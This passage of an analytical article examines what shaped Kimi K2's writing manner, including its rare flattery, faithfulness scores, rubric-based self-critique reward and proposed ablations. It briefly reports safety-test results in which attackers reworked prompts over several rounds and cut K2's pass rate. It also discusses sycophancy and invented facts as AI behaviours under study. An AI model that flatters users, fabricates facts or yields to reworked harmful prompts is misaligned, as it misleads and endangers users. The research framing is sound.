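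K2 is much more reliable when it has a document to work from. On FACTS Grounding, which checks whether answers stick to a supplied text, it scored 88.5, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 86.6. On a test of summaries, its hallucination rate was 1.1%, the lowest of the six models compared. On a third test, FaithJudge, its rate was 7.4%, compared with 6.8% for Gemini. Outside models judged the answers on all three tests.

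The self-critique reward probably doesn't explain those scores, because K2's training included a separate faithfulness judge. The Kimi Team took the idea for that judge from the FACTS Grounding evaluation, so K2's training resembled one of the tests it later did well on. The judge works only when there is a source to check against, so K2 could have learned to stay faithful to sources but still make things up when it has none.

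Moonshot's safety tests add a little evidence. Their misinformation category covers eleven topics, including hallucination and overreliance but also political opinions and unauthorised contracts, so its results are only weak evidence of how often K2 invents facts. K2 passed 97.3% of the plain prompts, more than the three other open models. When an attacker reworked the prompts over several rounds, its pass rate fell to 64.0%, below DeepSeek-R1 (84.1%) and Qwen3 (69.8%).

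### What else could explain K2's manner?

Pre-training probably gave K2 much of the knowledge behind its specific prose. Moonshot had a language model rewrite knowledge-rich text in varied styles and from different perspectives. An early version of K2 scored 28.9% on SimpleQA after a single pass over ten rewritten versions of the text, compared with 23.8% after ten passes over the original. For the final training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

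K2-Base scored 35.3% on SimpleQA and DeepSeek-V3's base model scored 26.5%, so K2 had a clear lead before any critic ranked its answers. K2-Instruct's 31.0% isn't directly comparable, because K2-Base saw five worked examples before each question. Rewriting pretraining text in many styles may have improved K2's prose too, but Moonshot measured only its effect on knowledge.

SFT could also explain this behaviour. If one of the models that wrote K2's example answers was a good writer, K2 could have copied its style. If Moonshot's filtering removed examples that opened with a compliment, K2 could have lost that habit before RL began. The hand-selected examples that Moonshot kept using during RL could have had the same effects.

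Other rewards could explain other traits. The token budget pushes K2 towards shorter answers. Safety training on disguised harmful requests may have taught K2 not to accept a user's framing, which is close to what Hua's characters tested.

One commenter on *AI induced psychosis* attributes K2's low sycophancy to training with little human feedback and more reliance on verifiable rewards. People do sometimes reward flattery, so less human feedback might well reduce it. But checking a maths answer doesn't measure whether K2 compliments the user. Moonshot also doesn't say how much of the critic's preference data came from people.

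The main evidence that the rubrics shaped K2's behaviour is how closely they match its unusual traits. K2 rarely flatters, rejects false beliefs bluntly and sounds too sure of itself, and the published rules against praise, self-justification and hedging would encourage these traits. Moonshot itself names the rubrics as the cause of the overconfidence. K2's high writing scores are weaker evidence because they could come from almost any part of training. The self-critique reward probably contributed to the unusual traits, but we can't tell how much from the match alone, since SFT examples chosen according to the same values would have a similar effect.

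Two days after the release of K2.5, K2's successor, three Moonshot staff members answered questions on Reddit, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is 'open,' 595GB, and built for agent swarms* (2026). Users said that K2.5 sounded like a generic assistant, and one asked what had happened to K2's personality. A staff member replied that every release changes the personality somewhat, and that personality is subjective and hard to evaluate.

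In another answer, a staff member wrote that keeping the same "writing taste" between versions is difficult because the reward model keeps changing. Moonshot tracks its models' creative writing with internal benchmarks and adjusts the reward models in response. So the people who trained K2.5 regard the reward as an important influence on its prose. They didn't say the same of K2, or say which change in the reward had made K2.5 blander.

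Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), K2.5 sometimes calls itself Claude, which is Anthropic's model. Moonshot's staff attributed this to the recent coding text they had added in pre-training, which often mentions Claude. Pre-training data can therefore affect how a Kimi model presents itself.

The change from K2 to K2.5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. K2.5 was built from a late checkpoint of K2's pre-training, so if pre-training had fixed K2's manner, K2.5 should have kept more of it. But Moonshot also changed the data, the judges and the tasks, and the complaints about the change came from users who chose to post on Reddit.

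The versions between them are even less informative. Willison's (2025) *Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905* reports that Moonshot advertised better coding for the September 2025 update. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* mentions early reports that K2 Thinking is good at creative writing, which is unusual for a reasoning model. Neither source separates the effect of the reward from the effects of the other changes.

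### The missing ablation

An ablation removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The Kimi Team published ablations for other parts of K2. To check that a technique for stabilising pre-training did no harm, for example, they trained two small models of 3 billion parameters, one with it and one without. For the self-critique reward, one comparison wouldn't be enough, because the method combines several ideas:

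| Run | Reward on open-ended prompts | What a comparison with the full run would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | K2's critic, all rubrics, updated during RL | |
| No open-ended RL | None | The total effect of training on these prompts |
| Separate reward model | A conventional reward model trained on the same preference data | The benefit of self-judging over the established method |
| No rubrics | The same critic with only its own preferences | The effect of the rubrics |
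| Frozen critic | The critic as it was after SFT | The effect of updating the critic |

Every run would need to start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same hand-selected examples, token budgets and temperature schedule. For the run without open-ended prompts, Moonshot could either drop them, which would give the policy less training, or replace them with maths problems, which would give it more practice at maths. Running both versions would show whether the choice matters.

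Each setting also needs more than one run, because two runs of the same setting can differ by as much as the effect being studied, as they did in Yang and colleagues' rubric-dropout experiment.

Human readers should compare the finished models' writing without knowing which run produced it. If readers truly prefer one model 55% of the time, about 780 comparisons, not counting ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring other traits doesn't require taste. A script could count the answers that open with a compliment, and SimpleQA could be used to measure wrong answers and refusals separately. Simulated conversations like Hua's would show whether the runs differ in how they treat a deluded user.

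Moonshot could do this with less compute on a small model, but the result might not hold for K2. One of its staff wrote in the Reddit session that most ideas that work at small scale fail at larger scales. Branching several short RL runs from K2's own SFT checkpoint would avoid that problem, but would require training a trillion-parameter model several times.

Outsiders can't run the full comparison, because Moonshot hasn't released the SFT checkpoint, the preference data or the open-ended prompts. They could still test whether K2-Instruct would rarely flatter users even without Moonshot's own post-training, by fine-tuning K2-Base on ordinary assistant examples. If the resulting model flattered as rarely as K2-Instruct does, the ban on opening praise would have had little flattery left to remove. If it flattered as much as other assistants, Moonshot's SFT data or its RL must have reduced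 the flattery.
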